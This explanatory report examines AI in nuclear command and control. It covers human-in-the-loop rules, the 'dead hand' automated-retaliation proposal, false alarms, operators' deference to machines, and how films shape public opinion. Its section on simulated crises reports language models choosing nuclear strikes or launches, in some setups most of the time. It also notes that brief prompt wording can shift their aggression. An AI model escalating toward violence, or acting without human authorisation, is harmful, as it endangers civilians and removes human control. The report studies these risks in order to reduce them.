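*Arms Control Today* ran two features on AI in nuclear operations in November 2026, one of them about reducing the risks. The other, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for "cooperative security agreements" that turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. The magazine's September editorial, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, was more specific. It called for military officials in every nuclear-armed country to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks, and for independent auditors to check that they follow good practice.

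The editorial also urged governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give presidents more time, which audits cannot do.

These demands are much harder to meet internationally than at home. Russia and China are unlikely to let outsiders audit their nuclear software, and the United States would probably refuse too. But Congress could require the Pentagon to report on its own AI tools, in a classified document if necessary, without waiting for any other country. It could also ask government auditors with security clearances to examine those tools. Such a law would be longer than a launch ban, but it would not need to define meaningful human control in a single sentence.

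Most of these critics would still keep the ban. Guerra, in *Modernizing Arms Control*, wants Congress to write a human-in-the-loop rule into law but does not think it is enough by itself. An article CNAS republished as *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) calls the American promise of human control "a valuable first step" and warns that such promises depend on circumstances. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation takes a similar view of the promises by the United States, Britain, France and China.

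The worry about false reassurance is plausible, but there is little support for it in the American record so far. Several senators still proposed stronger rules after Congress adopted its statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 defence law. The Senate committee rejected Senator Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but there is no sign that members did so because they thought the launch rule was enough.

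### The case for more AI in warning and planning

Supporters of more AI in nuclear command point to weaknesses in the present system. According to TechSpot, General Cotton argued for more AI when he led US Strategic Command, citing growing threats, too much data from sensors, and the command's need to protect itself from cyberattacks. He said advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently", though still with a human in the loop.

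The best argument for this view is that faster analysis in early warning could give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, contrasts this benefit with the danger of using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces, which could start an arms race if those countries began to doubt that they could retaliate. The same improvements in sensors and analysis might help a country both spot an attack and find its rival's missiles.

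Critics reply that better software can still create false confidence. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted Shanahan's warning that AI that combines many data sources could make leaders too sure of the picture they see. This is an argument for showing leaders where sources disagree, but not necessarily for keeping AI out of early warning. Here the critics and Strategic Command differ less about whether to use AI than about how much testing and independent checking it needs.

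### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) went much further than Strategic Command. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until very late. An enemy who believed the United States could not respond in time might be tempted to attack.

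They considered four ways to deal with this. The United States could build forces more likely to survive a first strike. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. It could place its own missiles close to its adversaries, in the hope that the shared danger would bring them to negotiate. Or it could build an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct US forces to carry it out.

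The article drew a lot of criticism. Besides pointing to the lack of real training data, Horowitz told Field that the United States had no need to hurry, because it could retaliate later with the forces that survived. Lowther and McGiffin had already objected that waiting means accepting a first strike, with many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic response could not stop warheads already on their way. It could save lives only by deterring an attack, or perhaps by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

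Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had turned the proposal into a straw man. He pointed out that people also make mistakes, especially under stress or in groups, and that nuclear safety has always come from layers of protection rather than perfect individuals. A separate article in War on the Rocks blamed "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets" for the lack of a more informed public debate. Russell found such Hollywood images unhelpful, and they also hindered his opponents.

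A later version is more detailed. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, propose that each new president sit down with advisers in peacetime, work through a wide range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. They argue that this would be better than the current arrangement, in which presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision without any practice. The system would have two modes:

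- **Manual:** when the system detects an attack, it shows the president the response closest to the one he chose earlier. The president still decides.
- **Automatic:** the system matches the attack to the closest response and authorises it without asking anyone. A president could switch to this mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, in order to deter an attack.

Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president has already decided.

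That claim shows that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify when the person must act. In automatic mode, a person does take a positive action, but months or years before the attack. A badly worded ban might allow this. To rule it out, the law would have to require a person to authorise each launch after receiving the warning. Manual mode would remain legal under such a ban, and many critics of automatic launch might support involving presidents in exercises.

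The timing of the decision matters because a president cannot foresee everything in peacetime. An attack might come from a rogue commander or follow a technical accident. The president might then want to call Moscow or Beijing before doing anything, but the software would only match the attack to the nearest scenario on its list.

The switch to automatic mode would also come when a mistake was most likely to be fatal. With the invented figures in the false-alarm example above, about half of a machine's alarms during a severe crisis would be false. Agreement between algorithms would reduce that share only to the extent that they failed in different situations. In automatic mode, no independent officer would be there to catch the remaining false alarms.

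If automation makes nuclear threats more believable, it does so for aggressors too. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in War on the Rocks, warn that another government could use an automated nuclear system to support aggression. It could, for example, seize territory and then announce that any attempt to retake it would trigger a launch that nobody could call off.

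No American administration is known to have adopted the proposal. According to Vox, nobody appears to be trying to build an AI doomsday machine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls automated retaliation highly risky and recommends against it in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Still, the proposal weakens Singer's claim that the idea is politically unthinkable, because two people with long experience in the US nuclear establishment have publicly argued for it twice. A ban would block the automatic mode they describe.

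Singer, Lowther and McGiffin all assume that hypersonic weapons leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. Singer concludes that governments should limit the weapons, while Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need a system that responds faster. The assumption may be too strong for glide vehicles, which launch on large rockets that infrared satellites can see, so an attack may be detected before its target is known. It fits hypersonic cruise missiles better because they are harder to detect from space.

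### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of accidental war a country should accept for a stronger deterrent, but much of it depends on questions of fact.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Would any government let a machine launch nuclear weapons? | A ban blocks a real possibility | A ban is mostly symbolic, as Singer believes |
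| Do people in a hurry check what a machine tells them? | Requiring a human decision gives real protection | They also need independent information and training, as Rautenbach's side argues |
| Does faster analysis leave leaders more time to think? | AI in early warning could make a crisis safer | AI could make a crisis move faster, as in *Artificial Escalation* |
| Would enough US weapons and leaders survive a first strike? | A president can wait, and automatic launch adds little | The case for a dead hand becomes stronger |
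| Do frightening films draw attention away from likelier dangers? | Campaigners should use them less, as Lee suggests | They may be a useful way to start a discussion |

Researchers can study the second and third questions in experiments and war games, and the last with surveys and controlled tests on viewers. The other two are harder to study because the answers depend on secret plans and on what leaders would do in a situation none of them has faced.

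## Are the scenarios plausible?

*Artificial Escalation* depends on the claim that AI in nuclear command could turn a small incident into a war. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence comes from games in which AI models play national leaders, false alarms during the Cold War, and what the US military has made public about its use of AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a national leader if a researcher describes a crisis and lists the possible moves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which the same model controlled eight fictional countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment in which newer models played against each other as the leaders of two nuclear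 powers.

Two more studies appeared in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with separate multiple-choice questions. The researchers work for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military AI for the US government. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to choose only the last move of a game.

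| Study | Models | Amount of play | Choices | Nuclear use | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 | 150 games of 14 turns | 27 actions | None by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0; 0.1–0.2% of actions by two others; about 7% by GPT-4-Base | None |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 steps, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | In 95% of games | None |
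| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 380,000 answers | Five for each crisis question | Under 2% of answers about crises | None |
| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 3,200 single moves | A scale from 0 to 10 | 0–100%, depending on the model, situation and language | None |

In the 2024 experiment, the models rarely launched nuclear attacks, except for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Developers do not normally release models in this state, so the other models' sudden changes of behaviour are more relevant. In some games, the score for aggressive actions rose by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues could find no reliable pattern in these increases.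 They called their work a proof of concept, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much more alarming, but it is due in large part to the rules of his game. His two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both players move at the same time, and the one who makes the more aggressive move generally gains territory. A player who gains enough territory wins. A model that holds back will therefore usually lose, as GPT-5.2 did in every game without a deadline that it played against another model.

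The 95 per cent also covers every game in which a player reached or passed the first step for using a nuclear weapon. Two of the higher steps are threats of a larger attack, so some of these games may have involved a threat rather than an explosion. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that randomly made some nuclear moves more severe turned it into all-out war.

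This accident rule is the closest any of the four studies comes to the plot of *Artificial Escalation*. A player who has an accident knows it was one, but the opponent sees what looks like a deliberate escalation. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. After any nuclear move, including a threat, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model ever chose one.

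GPT-5.2 was tested in three of the studies, and its results varied widely. In Payne's tournament, it crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to the crisis questions from Jensen and colleagues. In Touchent's game, it launched at least 93 per cent of the time in every situation and language.

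Part of the difference arises because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. But Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians.

Even the language of the instructions can affect whether a model launches. In a scenario where neither country was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent of the time in Japanese. It tended to write about the best strategy in English, while in Japanese it often brought up the harm to people. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

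Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in at least one answer and something milder in another. A president could not rely on an adviser who recommended a nuclear threat when first asked and restraint when asked again, whichever answer was better.

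Users can make a model less aggressive quite easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before each move. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and nuclear attacks stopped. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that. If such a short instruction can make a model this much less aggressive, a careless or hostile one might make it more aggressive.

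### Comparisons with human players

The Vox journalist Joshua Keating spent months reporting on AI and nuclear weapons. In a podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), he said that models tend to recommend nuclear use faster than human players do. None of the four studies in the table can show this, because none had human players. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised war games led to more nuclear use, but those games did not use language models.

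Two studies that compared language models with people left out nuclear weapons. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a fictional clash between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three versions of GPT played the same scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

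GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to let an AI weapon help with targeting, but all three models were also more likely to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people, since it made no significant difference whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

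*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four classroom simulations. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. A model that seems to behave like a person at the start of a crisis may therefore not do so later, although students in a classroom are a weak stand-in for a government.

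### What the games can show about a military system

Even if these games had human players, they would be weak evidence about software the Pentagon might install. They mostly test general-purpose chatbots in the role of a leader or chief adviser. A military system would probably have a narrower task, its own data and stricter instructions, and its users could question the results. TLDR, the system in *Artificial Escalation*, is closer to this description because it trains on military simulations.

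Jensen and colleagues warn that any finished system may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own evaluation. Their questions also left out some of the most useful things a leader can do in a crisis, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or sending a private message to the enemy.

The games don't show how likely a language model's advice is to start a war, but they still give officials a good reason to test the models thoroughly before asking them for advice.

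### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Real false alarms are better evidence of how people behave, because the people involved thought that the attack might be real.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers held an emergency conference and put missile crews on higher alert. Fighter jets took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

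Keating also described a night-time phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. By Brzezinski's account, his military aide first reported about 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation before calling the president, and his aide then rang back to say other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts disagree about whether this happened in November 1979 or in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm.

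The Soviet case began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. In fact, it had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov, the duty officer, had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had no authority to launch anything himself.

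Petrov reported a malfunction because the missile count was low, radar had not confirmed the launch, and he did not fully trust the new system. But he was far from certain, and he had to wait to find out whether he was right. Decades later, he said the odds had been about 50-50.

Both cases support what campaigners say about time, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about AI. Fairly simple computers produced the alarms, and people recognised the mistakes because they had a second source of information or a reason to doubt the first. Better software might have prevented the alarms or made them harder to question.

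Two cases also cannot show how often people make the right choice. They are famous partly because they ended well, and few people would have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war. Neither happened during fighting between the United States and the Soviet Union. Relations were very bad when Petrov saw the warning in September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. But an officer might have found the warning much easier to believe if an American submarine had just sunk a Soviet ship.

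The 1979 alarm also resembles the film in that American forces reacted before anyone had confirmed the attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later complained to Carter about how dangerous the mistake had been. If Soviet software had automatically raised its alert level in response to American alerts, as the Chinese system does in *Artificial Escalation*, six minutes might have been long enough for the false alarm to spread.

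### Whether people accept a machine's advice

The clearest military example of deference to machines comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence crews shot down one British and one American aircraft that their systems had misidentified as enemy missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that a person had the final say over firing both times. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

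People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a computer. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

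Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These figures are low partly because the AI was often right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the estimates rose to 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

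This is encouraging for the armed forces and is further evidence against the prediction that operators would accept almost any warning. But nothing was at stake for the cadets, who took part for a little extra course credit. They could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, which an officer usually cannot do with a warning based on thousands of sensor readings.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Relying on such testing is sensible if the tests resemble the real situation. TLDR has a good record before the film's crisis, so even well-trained officers would have had reason to trust it when it was given unfamiliar data.

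### AI in and near US nuclear command

Automation in nuclear forces is not new. In 2019, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green listed limited uses in early warning, targeting, launch control, missiles and aircraft. These relied on mature technology, and people often kept control of decisions before a launch. Officials now describe a larger role for AI. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, which could have meant anything from scheduling maintenance to analysing targets. There appears to be no public list of the AI tools in US nuclear command.

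Officials are much clearer about what they exclude. The Biden administration's 2022 policy, the American and Chinese presidents' statement of November 2024 and the defence law for fiscal 2025 all keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. Scott Anderson, who interviewed Keating for the podcast, said that as far as he knew, President Trump had not withdrawn the commitment with China. Several former heads of Strategic Command told Keating firmly that they wanted to keep a human in the loop. But Keating found that AI was entering the wider nuclear system through threat identification and decision support, which these commitments mostly allow.

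Conventional forces have gone further. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System analyses images and other data to help commanders find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an Army corps used it to do work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. US forces used Maven extensively against Iran in 2026, and senior commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

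Some of this work is closely related to nuclear weapons. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic, Daniel Boguslaw describes "left of launch" operations, in which a country uses sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike to try to stop an enemy missile before it takes off. The heads of the US Army and Navy used the term in a 2014 memo. Boguslaw argues that the military is adding AI to the systems that predict a nuclear launch and to those that identify what to attack to prevent one.

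Predicting a launch is harder than detecting one because there is no missile to see yet. A wrong prediction could lead the United States to attack another country's nuclear forces during a conventional war, an attack that might look like the start of a first strike. Boguslaw relies on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, which are usually better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has in service.

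General-purpose language models may also be getting closer to nuclear decisions. The Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over limits on military use. Keating said the two sides had reportedly disagreed about whether the military could use Anthropic's software while planning a response to an incoming missile attack. If so, the Pentagon wants at least the option to do this. That makes the games with language models somewhat more relevant, although planning missile defence is very different from advising a president to retaliate.

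### Which parts of *Artificial Escalation* hold up

Time pressure has the best support. Officials during the Cold War believed that a president might have only a few minutes, and missiles are at least as fast now. Deference to machines is also realistic, but the film probably exaggerates it. The Patriot crews trusted their systems too much, while Petrov and most of the cadets did not. In the film, officers on both sides accept one major recommendation after another.

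The film's link between conventional and nuclear systems is also plausible. American infrared satellites detect both kinds of missile, and left-of-launch operations could use conventional weapons against nuclear ones. TLDR's power to ready missile defences without human approval is plausible too, since Patriot and some other defensive systems already have automatic modes.

Much less evidence supports the 24 seconds in which American and Chinese software react to each other. No two countries' military AI systems are known to have escalated a real crisis this way. Two language models did escalate in Payne's games, but under rules that favour aggression. Campaigners compare the scenario to the stock market crash of 2010, but the algorithms in that crash could trade without human approval.

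No public evidence suggests that the United States has given a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or plans to, and the film does not show this either.

The plot also needs many things to go wrong in a row. If it has six main steps after the drone strays off course, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of reaching the end is 1 in 64. These numbers are invented, but every extra step makes a story less likely, even if the added detail makes it more convincing to watch.

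Even if this particular plot is unlikely, an accidental nuclear war is more likely, because one could start in many other ways. Data from a training exercise set off a false alarm in 1979, and a faulty chip did so in 1980.

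## Do films and stories change public opinion?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how *Artificial Escalation* affected its viewers. The best evidence on similar films comes from studies of the 1983 television drama *The Day After*. Survey experiments have also covered autonomous weapons and AI in general, but they mostly tested words and still pictures. Most of this research suggests that a frightening story can make people think and worry more about a danger for a few weeks, but rarely changes which policies they support.

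### The audience of *The Day After*

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on Sunday 20 November 1983, after much public controversy. More than 80 million Americans watched it, according to Crossen, Smith and colleagues in *Before and after the day after* (1986).

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how Americans thought about nuclear war, many of them on this film. The public was already pessimistic. About 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and 77 per cent supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and very few signed petitions or wrote to their representatives.

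After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more often and became more pessimistic about food, shelter and medical care after an attack, and about their own survival. Some also worried more, for at least a couple of weeks. Fiske cites the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who found that less-educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more, and that people who had read about or discussed the film were especially likely to think more about the issue. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the following night, found the film "not very upsetting overall", though older children were more upset than younger ones.

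Fiske cites 14 papers that looked for a change in what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons, and none found one. Some used national samples and others used students in a classroom, and they measured views from minutes to months after the broadcast. An earlier study found that *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the atomic bombings, made viewers more anxious but had no effect on their policy preferences.

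Fiske gives several reasons for this. People's political views mostly come from long-held values and the groups they belong to. Support for a freeze was already too high to rise much further. *The Day After* also showed the effects of a nuclear war without discussing how to prevent one. *Artificial Escalation* has a similar limitation.

The extra attention faded after several weeks. On this evidence, the Future of Life Institute was sensible to release its films just before UN meetings, when diplomats might still remember them. Congress takes most of a year to write a defence bill, so a film would probably have to come out shortly before a particular vote to have the same advantage.

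In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found broader effects. They questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Many of the changes also occurred among people who had not watched, so the publicity around the film probably caused part of the effect.

Respondents came to think they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and they were less keen to survive one. They also had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

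Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly because they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak reported that after the film, people thought about nuclear war more but believed less strongly that citizens could help prevent it, which is awkward for campaigners. The evidence on the second point is mixed, because Fiske had concluded from the earlier studies that the film made essentially no difference to people's sense of political influence.

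Good intentions did not lead to much political action either. The White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters or calls. Some people rang an antinuclear telephone line or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

A before-and-after survey also cannot separate a film's effect from the effects of other events in the same weeks. Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have made people more pessimistic about nuclear war. Crossen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by telephoning random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They found no shift in views of nuclear war or American armaments.

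The one surprise was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose nuclear build-up the antinuclear movement opposed. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film, which may partly explain the rise. The survey could only measure first reactions, but the studies from later weeks and months found no change in policy views either.

Longer-term trends do not suggest that *The Day After* had a lasting effect on fear of nuclear war. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out.

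### Reagan's reaction

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (1983) that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". This is the best evidence that the film affected him, but the rest of the entry makes it harder to argue that it changed his policy. He did not know whether the film would help the "anti nukes", and he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

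Two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He planned for Shultz to argue on ABC that "it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". His response fits Fiske's explanation of how such films work, which is that thinking more about an issue usually strengthens people's existing reactions. Seeing a city destroyed may therefore make supporters of disarmament want it more and believers in deterrence want a stronger deterrent.

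Craig (2023) takes the opposite view in *The Day After*, an article for the film's fortieth anniversary. He argues that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's language did become more conciliatory. He gave a speech in January 1984 about cooperation with the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

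But the film was only one of several possible causes, and two others appear in the same diary entry of 18 November. Reagan had just received a briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He had also talked with Shultz about setting up channels to Soviet leaders, whom he described as "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should reassure them. Some of his views were older than the film. In April 1982 he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

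Reagan's diary shows that the film made an impression on him, but nobody can know what he would have done without seeing it. The depressing film may have added to the effect of the briefing and the Soviet fears, though there is no good way to measure how much.

### The label "killer robots"

Some opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons blame the public's dislike of them on science fiction and on campaigners' use of the term "killer robots". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined this claim in a 2013 survey of Americans. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons". A majority opposed the weapons, and the choice of term made no difference. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

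She and a colleague, Kevin Young, then ran an experiment on the effect of fiction, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied the term for the weapons, as in the earlier survey. Neither the order of the questions nor the term had a significant effect on the views of the sample as a whole.

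People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The first result is only a correlation, and fans may differ from other people in many other ways. The second is better evidence of an effect because it compares fans with other fans, but fans were a small part of the sample.

This was also a mild test, since reading a list of film titles is very different from watching drones kill students in *Slaughterbots*. Young and Carpenter showed that reminding people of science fiction did not sway most of them, but a new film still could.

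### Horowitz and Carpenter on context

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how arguments, rather than labels, affect support for autonomous weapons. He asked Americans a question much like Carpenter's. Some received no background information, while others first read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. These descriptions increased support, and Horowitz concluded that public opposition was "contextual".

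Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons might violate the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Horowitz thought it was too early to claim this on the basis of public opposition.

Carpenter disagreed in a reply on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She pointed out that even in Horowitz's survey, 48 per cent of respondents given no background information opposed the weapons, while 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. She thought this was the best measure of public opinion in his study. His other respondents had to assume that the weapons were useful, but none had to imagine them malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also objected that the public conscience is about what people think is right, whereas Horowitz had mostly asked them to consider what would work.

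Horowitz replied that he had not tried to measure the public conscience. He had told some people that the weapons were no more effective than others, and had left out worse scenarios because Carpenter's survey had already shown that most people started out opposed. He also argued that people form real opinions while politicians and campaigners are trying to persuade them, so a survey with no context is not necessarily more realistic.

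Carpenter is right that the experiment was one-sided, but both sides of the debate agree that presentation can affect what people think of these weapons. Campaigners can use this, but so can officials who disagree with them. If a film persuaded the public that AI in nuclear command was dangerous, an official might win some people back by saying that the software protected the country from a surprise attack.

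The results on both sides may not apply outside the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most experiments have used American respondents, often with "terrorist" targets, which may have made people more willing to approve of the weapons. Horowitz also used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, although his baseline result was similar to Carpenter's.

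### Pictures and words about AI

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing a film's effect because they used pictures as well as text. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a hopeful sentence about how AI could improve lives, some read an alarming one about how it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some neither.

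Bingaman and colleagues also showed different pictures to different groups. One group saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, another saw friendly-looking robots, a third saw menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and a fourth saw no pictures. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, which gave each person a score from 0 (least supportive of AI) to 4 (most supportive).

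The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but the words had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the alarming one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence.

Words and pictures had more effect together. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the alarming sentence and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants. But these were the most extreme of 16 groups, and they differed in both words and pictures, so the gap does not show how much the pictures added.

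Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture until text helps them interpret it. If so, *Slaughterbots* may be more persuasive than *Artificial Escalation*, because Russell explains its message at the end. This is a guess, since the survey used one sentence and a couple of still pictures, which are much weaker than a film with characters and a plot. It also measured only immediate reactions, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

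Frightening fiction can also make a technology look exciting. Young and Carpenter found that science fiction fans were more worried about autonomous weapons, but other American surveys have found that regular viewers of science fiction are more favourable than average to AI and gene editing. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 adults, they were more supportive even of uploading human minds to computers, which the television series *Black Mirror* often portrays as a nightmare. These surveys cannot show that the stories caused the enthusiasm, because people who like new technology may watch more science fiction.

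Campaigners could test their own films fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to watch *Artificial Escalation*, read a briefing paper, do both, or watch an unrelated film. They could then ask about particular policies, such as a ban on machine launch or limits on decision support, and ask again a month later. If the film changed opinions only among people who also read the paper, campaigners would have a good reason to include their policy requests in the film.

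### What people in other countries say

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. It asked them directly whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating military AI, and then asked them to explain their answers.

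| Country | Said popular culture had influenced their view | Answered "don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| India | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 51% | 42% |
| France | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | Few (51% were unsure) | 76% |

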